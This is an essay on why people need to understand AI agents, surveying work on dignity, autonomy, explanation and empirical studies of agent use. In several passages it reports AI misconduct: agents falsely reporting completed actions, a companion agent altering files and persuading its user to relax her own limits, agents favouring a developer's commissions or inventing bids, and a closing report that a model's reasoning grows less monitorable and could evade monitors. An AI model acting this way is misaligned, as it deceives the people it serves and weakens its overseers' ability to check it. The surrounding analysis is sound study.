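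They also ask how AI could damage dignity if, as Kant held, nobody can lose it. Someone who says that a system violated a person's dignity must mean that it, or the people using it, treated him as if he had none. Status dignity, by contrast, depends on rank, conduct or merit, and people can lose it through humiliation. The two kinds of dignity lead to different complaints. If the firm falsely tells other suppliers that it dropped the foundry for bad work, the owner loses standing in his trade. If it ignores his calls, he may lose no standing, but he can say that it treated him as if he didn't matter.

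Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) replied in the same journal, in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, that writers should keep using the concept of dignity but define it more precisely. They want writers to specify which kind of dignity they mean, and whether they are concerned with what a designer intends or how a user feels. The two can differ, for example when a company copies a respectful design from one country to another, where people feel that it ignores their needs. The participants in Binns's study who complained of indignity were reporting how they felt.

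Lamberton and colleagues compare dignity to socioeconomic status. Income, education and occupation all contribute to a person's status, but none of them can replace it. They argue that autonomy and equality likewise contribute to dignity but cannot replace it. A system might increase people's autonomy while neglecting equality, or the reverse.

The comparison shows that no single value is a good substitute for dignity, but Macklin and Rueda and colleagues could reply that several values together are, and ask what dignity adds once someone has checked for autonomy, equality, fairness and respect. Lamberton and colleagues also argue that AI systems are so complex that people need a similarly complex concept to govern them, while a simple object such as a stapler can be assessed without dignity. But complicated problems often call for simple tools, and the complexity of the body doesn't give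 doctors a reason to use a vaguer word for fever.

Green, in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* (2025), defends the word "dignity" on political grounds. Human rights law bases protections against atrocities on dignity, and he thinks critics should not remove that basis before they have tested a better one. He too recommends defining the word more clearly. Green overstates the disagreement when he accuses Rueda and colleagues of wanting to banish the word, since they mainly object to using it loosely. Even if treaties need the word, it doesn't follow that a firm wrongs a supplier by refusing to explain itself.

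The best reply to Macklin is a case where a person's autonomy is respected but her dignity is not. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* gives the example of voluntary slavery. If respecting a person's dignity meant only respecting her autonomy, slavery would not offend her dignity if she freely chose it, and few people accept that. Oshana would answer that a slave isn't autonomous even if she chose slavery, so the example depends on which account of autonomy one holds.

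Linda Barclay's example is harder to answer. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, she argues that respecting people and their autonomy is not the same as treating them with dignity. Her concern is that staff treat some patients as social inferiors, by being rude or contemptuous or by disregarding their privacy. A nurse can get a patient's consent to every procedure and still talk about him as if he were not in the room. He has made all his own decisions, so the insult isn't mainly a matter of autonomy.

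### Chatbots and self-respect

People can also fail to respect themselves, and *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that this often happens when they use chatbots. Vaassen also invented GOV-1, but this argument is different. It draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that people with dignity can make claims on one another. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she can tell him to move without having to persuade him that the world would then contain less pain. He shows respect by moving and apologising. By making the demand, she treats him as someone who can understand her claim, so each recognises the other's standing.

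Problems arise when only one side can recognise the other's authority. According to legend, the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul. Van der Rijt and colleagues imagine senators who must treat the horse's "opinions" as a colleague's. The senators would be accepting a kind of submission, because they would grant the horse authority over them while it could never recognise theirs. Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that present chatbots resemble the horse, except that chatbots can produce convincing apologies and expressions of concern. They therefore think that people who treat a chatbot as an equal fail to respect themselves, particularly when a company pressures them into it.

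Van der Rijt and colleagues discuss four uses:

- Looking things up is usually harmless. Asking for the weather in Oslo presupposes nothing about the chatbot's judgement, but asking which sources on the Middle East are reliable does.
- A helpdesk chatbot can rebook a ticket without offending anyone. A customer with a complaint also wants someone to acknowledge that the company wronged her, and a chatbot can't sincerely do that.
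- Advice is a problem when the chatbot presents it as its own, because people who take advice normally treat the adviser as someone with experience and responsibility.
- Companionship is the worst case, since its whole point is to treat the chatbot as a friend or partner.

The example about the Middle East seems too strict. A reader can treat the chatbot's answer as a rough summary of what other people consider reliable, just as she might consult a restaurant guide without respecting it as a person. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that using a chatbot as a search tool may reduce the problem, but they doubt that even experienced users can always resist its humanlike manner.

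Their complaint is mostly not about understanding. Even if engineers could explain every word a helpdesk chatbot produced in terms any customer could follow, the chatbot would still be unable to respect the customer. An opaque ticket machine offends nobody's self-respect, because nobody has to treat it as an equal. Understanding can help people remember what they are dealing with, but that makes it a means of protecting self-respect rather than an end in itself.

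One part of the account bears on explanation. Van der Rijt and colleagues hold that a person who refuses a reasonable demand ordinarily owes the other person a reason, and that dismissing a complaint as unworthy of a reply offends dignity. They add that an insincere justification is also an insult, because it is a way of managing people instead of answering them. So the foundry's owner would have grounds to complain if the firm ignored his question, and he might also have grounds if the agent wrote a warm letter about eleven valued years that nobody at the firm had read. The officer can give him a sincere answer only if she knows the reason or admits that she doesn't.

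### Explaining things to people who cannot use the explanation

The strongest arguments from autonomy apply to people who can do something with an explanation. A woman with advanced dementia may have to move because a computer system assigns the rooms in her care home. She can't plan for the move, challenge it or remember the reason for more than a minute. Her daughter could use an explanation on her behalf, but that is only a reason to explain the move to the daughter. A nurse who wheels the woman to her new room without a word, as he would a trolley, still seems to wrong her.

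Philosophers disagree about whether this involves her dignity. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses three gravely ill British infants whose parents and doctors disagreed about treatment. It describes Suzy Killmister's view that dignity is the capacity to uphold one's own principles. On her view, people who can't reason in this way still matter morally but don't have dignity. The paper argues instead that people who aren't agents can have dignity too. On the paper's view, the nurse should speak to the woman because of who she is, even though she can't use what he tells her.

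Macklin could accept this and say that respect for persons already covers it. The case shows that respect for autonomy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the word "dignity" is necessary, and the choice of word makes little difference to the woman.

The case also separates dignity from the final value of understanding. On Vredenburgh's account, explanations have final value because people who grasp them can relate properly to their institutions. An explanation the woman can't grasp doesn't have that value for her, but dignity may still require the nurse to offer one kindly and in simple words. He also needs to know something true to tell her, so an opaque system could make it harder to treat her with respect, even though she wouldn't have understood a transparent one.

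Suppose a hospital's system ranked a dying man too low for a transplant, he has a week to live, and no appeal could succeed in time. He could understand an explanation of the ranking but couldn't use it to plan. Vredenburgh could say that it would still let him judge how the hospital had treated him, and van der Rijt and colleagues could say that his question deserves an answer. Neither reason depends on his living long enough to act on the explanation. The explanation might hurt him, so the hospital should let him decide whether to hear it.

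The foundry's owner may be in a similar position. Suppose he has already sold the business and calls on his last day at work. He has no more orders to win and doesn't want the firm to change anything, but he would like to know what he did wrong. The officer could spend an hour searching the records and ring him back, or tell him honestly that an agent made the choice and nobody knows why. Either response would treat his question as worth answering. It is much harder to argue that his dignity required the firm to buy a less capable agent so that somebody could always give him the reason.

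## The argument applied to agents that act for people, since 2024

Loan applicants and defendants receive decisions that somebody else has made about them, whereas an AI agent makes decisions on its user's behalf. The procurement officer's agent negotiates for her, and she wants it to succeed. So the arguments for explaining decisions to the people they affect don't automatically apply to her.

### What changes when AI acts for someone

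The person using an agent, or her firm, chose it and can stop using it. Vredenburgh's right to explanation is meant for institutions that people can't leave, so someone who could easily switch to another agent has little claim under it. An employee whose firm makes her use one agent has a stronger claim. Everyone else would have one too if landlords and clinics dealt only with agents.

The agent also speaks in the officer's name. An applicant who can't understand a lender's refusal doesn't have to answer for it, but the foundry's owner expects the officer to answer for what her agent did. Brand and Nannini worried about a bank employee who could only say that "the AI said so". The employee at least sees each application before approving the recommendation, while the officer may first hear of a decision from the person it hurt.

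The officer's instruction was also incomplete. A lender could show an applicant its rule, because the rule exists before she applies. But when the officer asked for "reliable parts at a good price", no exact rule existed until the agent filled in what she had left out. An explanation would therefore have to include how the agent interpreted her request.

The officer also sees few of the agent's steps. Vaassen's student knows that GOV-1 will judge her, so she knows there is something to find out, but the officer may not even know that the agent has made a decision. If the agent works smoothly, she has no reason to ask.

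### Whom the agent serves

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues describe a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They count an assistant as misaligned if it favours one of these too much at another's expense. For example, an agent that prefers sellers who pay its developer a commission favours the developer over the officer, while one that invents a rival bid to win her a discount favours her over everyone she trades with.

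They also discuss how an assistant may influence its user, by reasoning with her or by manipulating her. It has more opportunity to do either than an advertisement, because it may know her habits and talk to her every day.

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment with the user's interests. A year of buying sound castings is good evidence that the officer's agent is competent, but weaker evidence that it is loyal, because a disloyal agent could also have bought sound castings from whichever seller paid the commission. So the record alone may not justify deference in Raz's sense, but an auditor who had seen the developer's contracts could supply the missing evidence of loyalty.

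### Staying competent in one's own trade

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) is about whether a person still governs herself within one domain of skill, such as medicine or finance. Most philosophers who write about autonomy and AI instead consider a person's life as a whole. The paper divides autonomy within a domain into skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in it, and authentic value-formation, which is the capacity to form values and preferences there that are genuinely one's own. The officer could lose either at work and still govern the rest of her life.

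Competence depends partly on noticing when something has gone wrong. A gardener can see that a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient has spoiled a scan by breathing. AI systems seldom give such signals, and they can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a user who can't tell when to doubt a system can't track whether her decisions serve her own aims. Their argument concerns systems that advise a person who then decides. The difficulty is probably greater with an agent, because the officer sees a finished order rather than a suggestion she could compare with her own view.

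Competence can also fade or fail to develop. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study of auditors with similar experience, in which those who had mostly used audit support systems were worse at audit tasks. They also cite a study in which students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool's help, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once the tool was removed. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this study didn't look at long-term effects.

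The threat to values is harder to detect. Suppose the officer used to care whether a supplier trained apprentices, but the agent doesn't record this. If the question stops coming up, her priorities as a buyer have changed without her deciding to change them. The new view would be her own if she had thought it over and decided that apprentices were none of her business.

Not every loss of this kind matters. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be no worse off if she writes better programs with AI. They think losing autonomy in making decisions or control over one's values is much more serious. But few officers would miss having to decide between two sellers of identical screws. The loss seems serious when the decision involves a view about what to pursue or how to treat people, as the decision about the foundry does.

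### Agents that explain themselves

An agent could help its user understand it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose conversations in which a language model works out what the user knows and where she is confused, then uses this to help her form a better mental model of how it behaves. They compare the model to a good teacher. They contrast these conversations with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internal parts.

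The officer's agent might notice that she knows a great deal about castings but has never asked what it does when a seller doesn't reply. It could tell her that it counts two unanswered emails as a refusal. To check whether she had understood, it could then ask what she thinks it would do if a foundry's only salesman went on holiday.

Kim and colleagues say that interpretability research has mostly treated explanations as a means to goals such as debugging or trust, and that their approach values improving human understanding in itself. But the reason they stress is that people shouldn't fall behind increasingly powerful models. This makes understanding sound more like a means of keeping some control, so their proposal gives less support than its wording suggests to the view that understanding is valuable in itself.

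They admit that the method suits cooperative models better than deceptive ones. A conversation may miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could mislead its user, so they think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. Writing in 2025, they thought that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that this gave people time to catch up. They also suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery, and check whether its explanations fit what the researchers observe. The officer can't alter the agent's internal workings, but she could compare its account with the emails it sent.

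An honest agent also poses a difficulty. Information about what the officer understands and tends to overlook would help it persuade her as well as teach her. An agent whose developer takes commissions should not be her only source of information about them.

### The mathematics released in October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had to ask what is missing when a machine delivers correct results that people can't follow. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and an unreleased model produced most of the papers (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

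Some 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems, so the computer might have verified a proof of something slightly different from what mathematicians had asked. The officer has a similar problem, since an agent could misread "reliable parts at a good price" and then perfectly achieve the wrong goal. By then, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

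Even a correct Lean proof may teach a reader little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that such proofs are long, often pedantic, and unlike the papers mathematicians write for each other. The ordinary papers in the release weren't always better. One mathematician who tried to read the solution to a favourite problem told Information Age that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

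Mathematicians had raised this concern before the release. On 11 September, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding (quoted in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called for a "return to a vision of science that centers human understanding". It has more than a thousand members, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. They pledge not to work for AI companies or write papers with chatbots, and a stricter group uses no AI in research.

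These statements seem to favour the end view, but mathematicians also have practical reasons to want understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, an open letter of June 2026, says experts' understanding is essential for using mathematics and for finding significant new questions. If machines came to do both better than people, only the end view would explain what mathematicians had lost.

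Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he replies to the medallists that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, and no one person can fully absorb it. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. They could, but only if someone wants to do the work, and the mathematician David Bessis asks in The Philadelphia Inquirer what incentive anyone will have once the famous problem is solved.

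The case from mathematics doesn't transfer directly to purchasing. Mathematicians want to understand the theorem, not the system that proved it. Also, if a proof is meant to give people insight, it partly fails when nobody gains any, but a casting bought by an agent fits the machine even if nobody knows why the agent bought it.

### Four purposes, and an agent that never errs

The October release also motivates the proposal by Zhu and colleagues. They consider tasks that AI performs and checks more reliably than it would with human help, and ask why people might still need to understand anything about them. They identify three purposes of understanding as a means and one as an end:

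- Reflective agency is working out what to pursue, and why one's preferences may change.
- Effective action is achieving a goal one has already accepted, which includes finding faults and knowing when to rely on a system.
- Collective governance concerns who may decide, how they handle trade-offs and who answers for the result.
- Epistemic value is the value of understanding for its own sake, as when someone is simply curious.

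Suppose the officer investigates and finds that the agent compared suppliers by a simple formula:

cost per casting = price + (share delivered late × €100)

The foundry charges €41 and delivered 3% of its castings late. If each percentage point counts as €1, its total cost is €41 + €3 = €44. The new supplier charges €40 and delivers 2% late, so its total cost is €40 + €2 = €42.

To act effectively, she needs to know whether these figures are right. If the foundry delivered late only because of a flood, its real cost is €41, and the agent chose the wrong supplier. She can correct this only if she knows that lateness determined the agent's choice.

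Now suppose the agent never errs, meaning it always achieves the goal it was given. The flood really happened and the figures are right, so she no longer has to check either. She may still need to know some things to use what the agent buys, such as when the new supplier closes for the summer, but she has lost her main practical reason to ask about the foundry.

Her reason from reflective agency still holds. She can see from the formula that keeping the foundry would cost €2 a casting, or €20,000 a year if the firm buys 10,000. When she wrote her instruction, she hadn't considered what eleven years of dealings were worth to her. She may find they are worth €5,000 a year but not €20,000. The agent made no mistake in leaving this out, because she had no view for it to follow until she saw the price.

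Collective governance is another reason for her to understand the agent. The €20,000 belongs to the firm, so she may not be entitled to spend it out of loyalty to a supplier. The finance department may have told the agent to favour sellers who accept late payment, while the factory would rather keep a foundry it knows. An agent can carry out either policy flawlessly, but people at the firm need to know which one it is following, who chose it and who can change it. Zhu and colleagues add that understanding doesn't by itself resolve such conflicts or make a decision legitimate.

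She may also be curious. If the agent has found that the foundry's castings run late after heavy rain, she might enjoy learning why, even though she will never buy from it again.

| Purpose | What the officer wants to know | If the agent never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Effective action | Did the flood cause the late deliveries? | She no longer needs to check. |
| Reflective agency | What would it cost to keep the foundry? | She still has to decide whether loyalty is worth it. |
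| Collective governance | Who chose the agent's policy, and who can change it? | The firm still has to settle whose priorities count. |
| Epistemic value | Why does rain delay the castings? | She can still be curious. |

This result is harder to defend if the agent is more powerful. Suppose it could also predict what the officer would want after careful reflection, and kept the foundry only if she would have chosen to pay for it. She would not have to think about the choice to get the outcome she would have endorsed. Zhu and colleagues class reflective agency as a means, but here it would not be needed to bring about that outcome. It would matter only if people have reason to form their preferences themselves, which is much closer to the view that reflective agency is an end. The same is true of collective governance, where a government would not have a good reason to stop holding elections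 even if a system could predict every result correctly.

The foundry owner's question doesn't fit neatly under any of the four purposes. The firm could answer him without changing the officer's goals or correcting the agent. He has no part in governing the firm, and he is the one who wants to know. If the firm owes him a reply, it does so however well the agent performs. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete.

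They also describe how a firm could build an agent around these purposes. The firm would first specify who should understand what, why, in how much depth and at what expense. For example, it could specify that the officer should be able to say what it costs to keep each long-standing supplier before she renews the agent's instructions each year. The agent could rerun last year's orders under several goals so she could compare the results. These trials would stay separate from the live system, so that her passing interest in loyalty didn't change what the firm bought without anyone noticing.

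So far this is only a proposal. Zhu and colleagues tested it on two invented cases, a material for storing energy and a community choosing where to invest in energy. They judged their own designs, which they acknowledge invites confirmation bias, and didn't measure whether the designs improved anyone's understanding. They also concede that a firm's existing tools and habits may already serve the same purpose.

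### Lawyers, staff and chauffeurs

People have always delegated work they don't understand. A lawyer's client seldom knows court procedure, and a director can't follow everything three thousand employees do. Nobody thinks the client or the director has lost control of their life, so it may seem unfair to expect someone who delegates to an AI agent to understand more.

The comparison is right about methods, since the client doesn't need to know how her lawyer found a precedent. But she keeps control of the goal. In many legal systems her lawyer can't settle the case without her consent, and he has to explain the offer well enough for her to decide. She also knows roughly what he may not do, such as work for the other side, and that he could lose his licence for it.

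Shared common sense also fills in much of what an instruction leaves out. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, gives the example of a passenger who controls a car indirectly by telling her chauffeur where to go. If she tells him to hurry, she needn't add that he should not drive across a playground. Agents have learned much of this common sense from human writing. But the officer has less experience of where an agent's common sense fails, and the agent that mistook a polite reply for a refusal would have surprised her more than a careless clerk would.

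A human delegate can also answer for what he did. If a junior buyer had dropped the foundry, the officer could have asked him to ring its owner and apologise. Zhu and colleagues point out that handing a technical judgement to AI doesn't determine who answers for the consequences. They cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system she had little power to control. The officer could easily be blamed in this way.

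Most of these differences are not permanent. If developers were liable for their agents' actions, auditors tested the agents' loyalty and firms kept usable records, the officer could rely on her agent much as she relies on a lawyer. Clients can ignore their lawyers' methods because courts, regulators and professional bodies monitor those methods. The objection therefore counts against requiring every user to understand how an agent operates, but it gives users no reason to stop asking what the agent's goals are or whom it serves.

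### The time that understanding takes

People delegate to save time, and understanding the agent takes some of that time back. Suppose the officer's agent places 80 orders a week and saves her ten hours. If she spent six minutes understanding each order, she would lose eight of those hours. That time also matters to her autonomy, since she could have spent it on something she chose.

She could be more selective. If she spent an hour a month on the agent's goals and rules, and 40 minutes on each of three old suppliers it proposes to drop, that would take three hours a month. She would keep most of the time she saved and still cover the decisions in which her own values are most likely to matter. The right selection will vary, because people differ in which tasks they want to hand over.

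Zhu and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the burden. Orders can go ahead and the officer can learn about them later from the records, unless she needs to understand them for a decision she has to make now. They warn that a busy firm may then put off the learning indefinitely, so somebody has to be responsible for it. A firm can also divide the work. The finance department can understand the payment rule, an engineer the logs and the officer the suppliers, provided they know whom to ask and can combine their knowledge. When one of them leaves, the firm should check that the successor understands the job and hasn't just received the files.

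### Giving up understanding by choice

Some people will still prefer not to know. Whether they may make that choice depends partly on why control over an agent matters. Nyholm treats understanding as one dimension of control, along with whether a thing follows one's wishes and whether one can monitor it, intervene, change it or stop it. Several people can divide these dimensions among themselves, so the officer could keep the power to stop the agent and leave understanding it to an engineer.

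Nyholm thinks people value some forms of control for their own sake, above all self-control, which philosophers have connected with virtue, autonomy and dignity. Debates about AI usually treat control as a means to safety. If that were its only value, people could give up understanding their AI agents whenever something else kept them safe, as passengers do on a train. Nyholm suggests that some AI systems extend the agency of their users, because they pursue their users' goals. Controlling such a system would then be a form of self-control, and losing control of it would be a little like losing control of a car after drinking too much.

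This argument works only if the agent pursues its user's goals. An agent that secretly serves its developer does not extend the officer's will. Nyholm also applies the idea to organisations. The purchasing agent mainly extends the firm's agency, so the self-control involved may be largely the firm's. The argument fits a private person better, such as the tenant whose agent writes to her landlord.

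Even if control over an agent is valuable as an end, people can still choose to give it up, as they often do with other things they value that way. A cellist who stops playing to spend more time with her children loses something good for its own sake, and she may be right to do it. Nyholm, too, thinks that people can want too much control. The end view therefore allows the officer to choose ignorance, though it implies that she loses something by it even if the agent always serves her well.

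The choice does have to be hers. If the firm gives her 400 orders a day to approve, she hasn't waived anything. She must also know roughly what she is giving up, including what the agent may do in her name, so she can't waive all understanding from the start. And she needs to be able to change her mind. Kant allowed people to postpone their enlightenment but not to renounce it. The deskilling that Buijsman and colleagues describe could turn a postponement into a renunciation, because after ten years the firm might have nobody left who can judge a foundry.

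She also cannot waive anything on behalf of other people. The foundry's owner never agreed to go without an answer, so if the firm owes him one, someone there, not necessarily the officer, has to be able to look for it.

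## What studies of people working with AI agents show

The case for understanding AI agents depends partly on facts about people. Premise 3 is that agents now shape what people do and what others do in their name. On the means view, premise 2 is also a factual claim, because it implies that people who don't understand these influences lose some control over their lives. Researchers have started to study people who use agents, but much of the relevant evidence still comes from chatbots and tutoring programs, which leave people to act for themselves.

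### What people would hand over to an agent

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 adults in the United States, all of whom had used AI before, how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The study used 45 scenarios from nine areas of life, such as travel, money and mental health. Each person rated one scenario from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings.

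People wanted to hand over the whole task in 15.0% of the ratings and none of it in 16.0%. On a scale from 0 to 4, desired delegation averaged 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, compared with 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Trust in the agent mattered most, and each extra point of it on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 points less. Wheeler and colleagues connect this worry with "experiential value", the value people get from taking part in an activity, apart from its result. The link is small, since even an extremely worried person would delegate only about 0.3 points less than someone who wasn't worried at all.

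The survey gives premise 1 some support, because people wanted to keep part of many tasks that they imagined an agent could do completely. But a person may want to keep cooking because she enjoys it, without thinking about governing her life. Ratings of how much a task affects identity or long-term well-being did not independently predict delegation, although defenders of premise 1 might expect people to hold on to tasks that rate highly. The analysis adjusted for differences between areas of life, which may have hidden part of such an effect.

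Wanting to take part in a task is also different from wanting to understand an agent, since someone who writes his own wedding speech has no agent to understand. When people described in their own words how they would like the AI to do a task, only 3.3% of 2,156 usable answers asked for sources, reasons or proof that it had acted, and 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule. These figures suggest that explanations aren't the first thing people think of when they imagine an agent. They don't show that people are indifferent to explanations, because nobody asked about them directly. People's preferences might also change after a real agent made a mistake, such as cancelling the wrong subscription.

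### Failures that users miss

Agents have already surprised many of their users. *Babysitting AI Agents* draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model searched the posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user hadn't expected. It found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 types. These numbers don't measure how often agents fail, because people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences, and many of the posts came from coding communities.

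In about one failure in ten, the agent reported an action it had never taken. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user discovered that it had left one unchanged. The procurement officer would have the same problem if her agent reported asking the foundry for a quote when it hadn't.

In the summer of 2026, 73 experienced users of agents each read scenarios showing five of the failure types and rated how serious each type was and how easy it was to notice. They generally judged the more serious types harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they were judging what they would notice, which may differ from what they do notice. They may also have rated some failures as serious because a user could miss them.

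Users' memories were also unreliable. Before they saw the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure. None mentioned excessive flattery and apology, though 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it. This matters for Raz's defence of deferring to a system with a good record. If the officer's only record is her impression that the agent seldom goes wrong, she may have forgotten some failures and never noticed others.

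These results support premise 3, since the agents did things in their users' names that the users didn't want. They support premise 2 less directly. A person can't correct an action she doesn't know about, but to correct it she may only need evidence of what happened. One participant stopped trusting the agent's summaries and began checking every changed file, which doesn't require knowing why the agent changed it. People who had experienced a type of failure also rated it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it or just got used to it.

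### Knowing how an agent works

If understanding how an agent works were enough to keep people in charge, those who build their own agents should be in the best position. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, agents that people treat as friends or partners. The women had added features such as memory, software tools and timers that activated the agents at set intervals. Nine of the women described their agents as romantic partners.

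One woman had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. She was moved when her agent, activated later by a timer, searched the school's website. She knew that she had programmed the timer, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". Another woman knew that AI was not conscious but still felt that her companion was more like a being with a soul.

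The woman with the timer was right about the mechanism. Her program determined when the agent woke, and the model selected what it did next. She went further only in describing that selection as something he wanted. So a person can understand how an agent works and still experience it as someone with wishes. This weakens the hope that better understanding will protect people's self-respect by reminding them what they are dealing with.

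The women's knowledge helped them set limits, though not always in time. One restricted her agent to reading files after it had modified some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Another kept the right to intervene, but her agent's output persuaded her to loosen her own rules. She deleted much of the text that instructed the agent, at what she called its "strong suggestion".

Feng and colleagues also examined the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects for companions and assistants. One assistant's code holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another assistant has a written instruction not to repeat offers that the user has declined, but no code enforces it. A user can't tell from a conversation which kind of limit applies. Even if she knows a good deal about language models in general, she may not know whether a particular agent will be held to her refusal,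 because that depends on the agent's rules.

The interviews therefore suggest that premise 2 is plausible only if its "certain grasp" includes such rules. They can't show how much difference knowledge makes, because the study had no comparison group of users who didn't know how their companions worked. All ten women came from one social media platform, and the researchers did not independently check what the women said about their systems.

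### People who let a chatbot decide

A chatbot can influence what people do without acting for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

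Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower. They looked for chatbots that confirmed false beliefs, users who let the chatbot judge right and wrong for them, and users who left value-laden actions to it. After a first screening, another Claude model rated each conversation from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

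Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort users' beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, and the chatbot supplied them, along with emojis and the time to send the message.

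About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) also showed signs that people had actually acted against their values, such as regret over a message the chatbot had drafted. The true number is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They may not have noticed what they were giving up, or, as Sharma and colleagues allow, they may have wanted to defer to the chatbot.

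This supports a version of premise 3 for chatbots, at least in a small share of conversations. It is less relevant to premise 2, because nobody measured what the users understood. The definition of disempowerment also depends only on outcomes. By that definition, a person who follows an opaque system isn't disempowered if her beliefs are true and she acts according to her values, however little she understands. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't count it as disempowerment when someone who has GPS loses the ability to navigate by the stars. Their method can therefore detect losses that matter on the means view, but not those that count as losses only on the end view.

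### What students keep when the help stops

A person needs some skill in a subject to judge an agent's work in it, and experiments with AI tutors show how AI help can affect that skill. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a field experiment in high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which students with unrestricted access to a tutor based on the language model GPT-4 did better during practice but worse afterwards when they worked without it. A version with guardrails designed for learning largely avoided this harm.

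*AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* summarises a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in an undergraduate physics course. Students who used a structured AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an active learning class, and they reported more engagement and motivation.

The results are compatible, but the trials differed in their students and subjects as well as their tutors, so comparing them does not establish that structure made the difference. The best evidence that structure matters is the comparison within Bastani's experiment, where the guardrails mainly prevented a loss.

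Buçinca and colleagues (2026) designed decision support, which is closer to the officer's situation, to improve people's learning as well as their accuracy. According to Zhu and colleagues, learning improved less consistently. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern for a program that learns from recorded interactions what kind of support to give. People's decisions consistently became more accurate, but they learned more only in specific instances. If deliberate attempts to teach people succeed only sometimes, a firm shouldn't expect its buyers to learn about castings just by working beside an accurate agent.

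All three studies measured how well people knew a subject, not how well they understood the AI system. A student could know how her AI tutor chooses its hints and still fail the mathematics exam. So the studies bear on premise 2 only where it concerns the skills a person needs to judge an agent's work, which Mill compared to muscles. The people studied were also still learning, whereas the officer already knows her job and may lose her skill more slowly or in a different way.

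### Whether to believe an agent's displayed reasoning

Many agents display text that reads like a record of their reasoning, but the officer can't generally assume that it is a true account of why the agent acted. She might read that the foundry was slow to reply and that the agent therefore compared other sellers. The model generates this text, which can omit something that influenced the choice or include a reason that made no difference to it. The text can still give her a lead, such as an email that she can go and read.

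Developers also search this text, known as a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well such searches work. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The overview states that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions.

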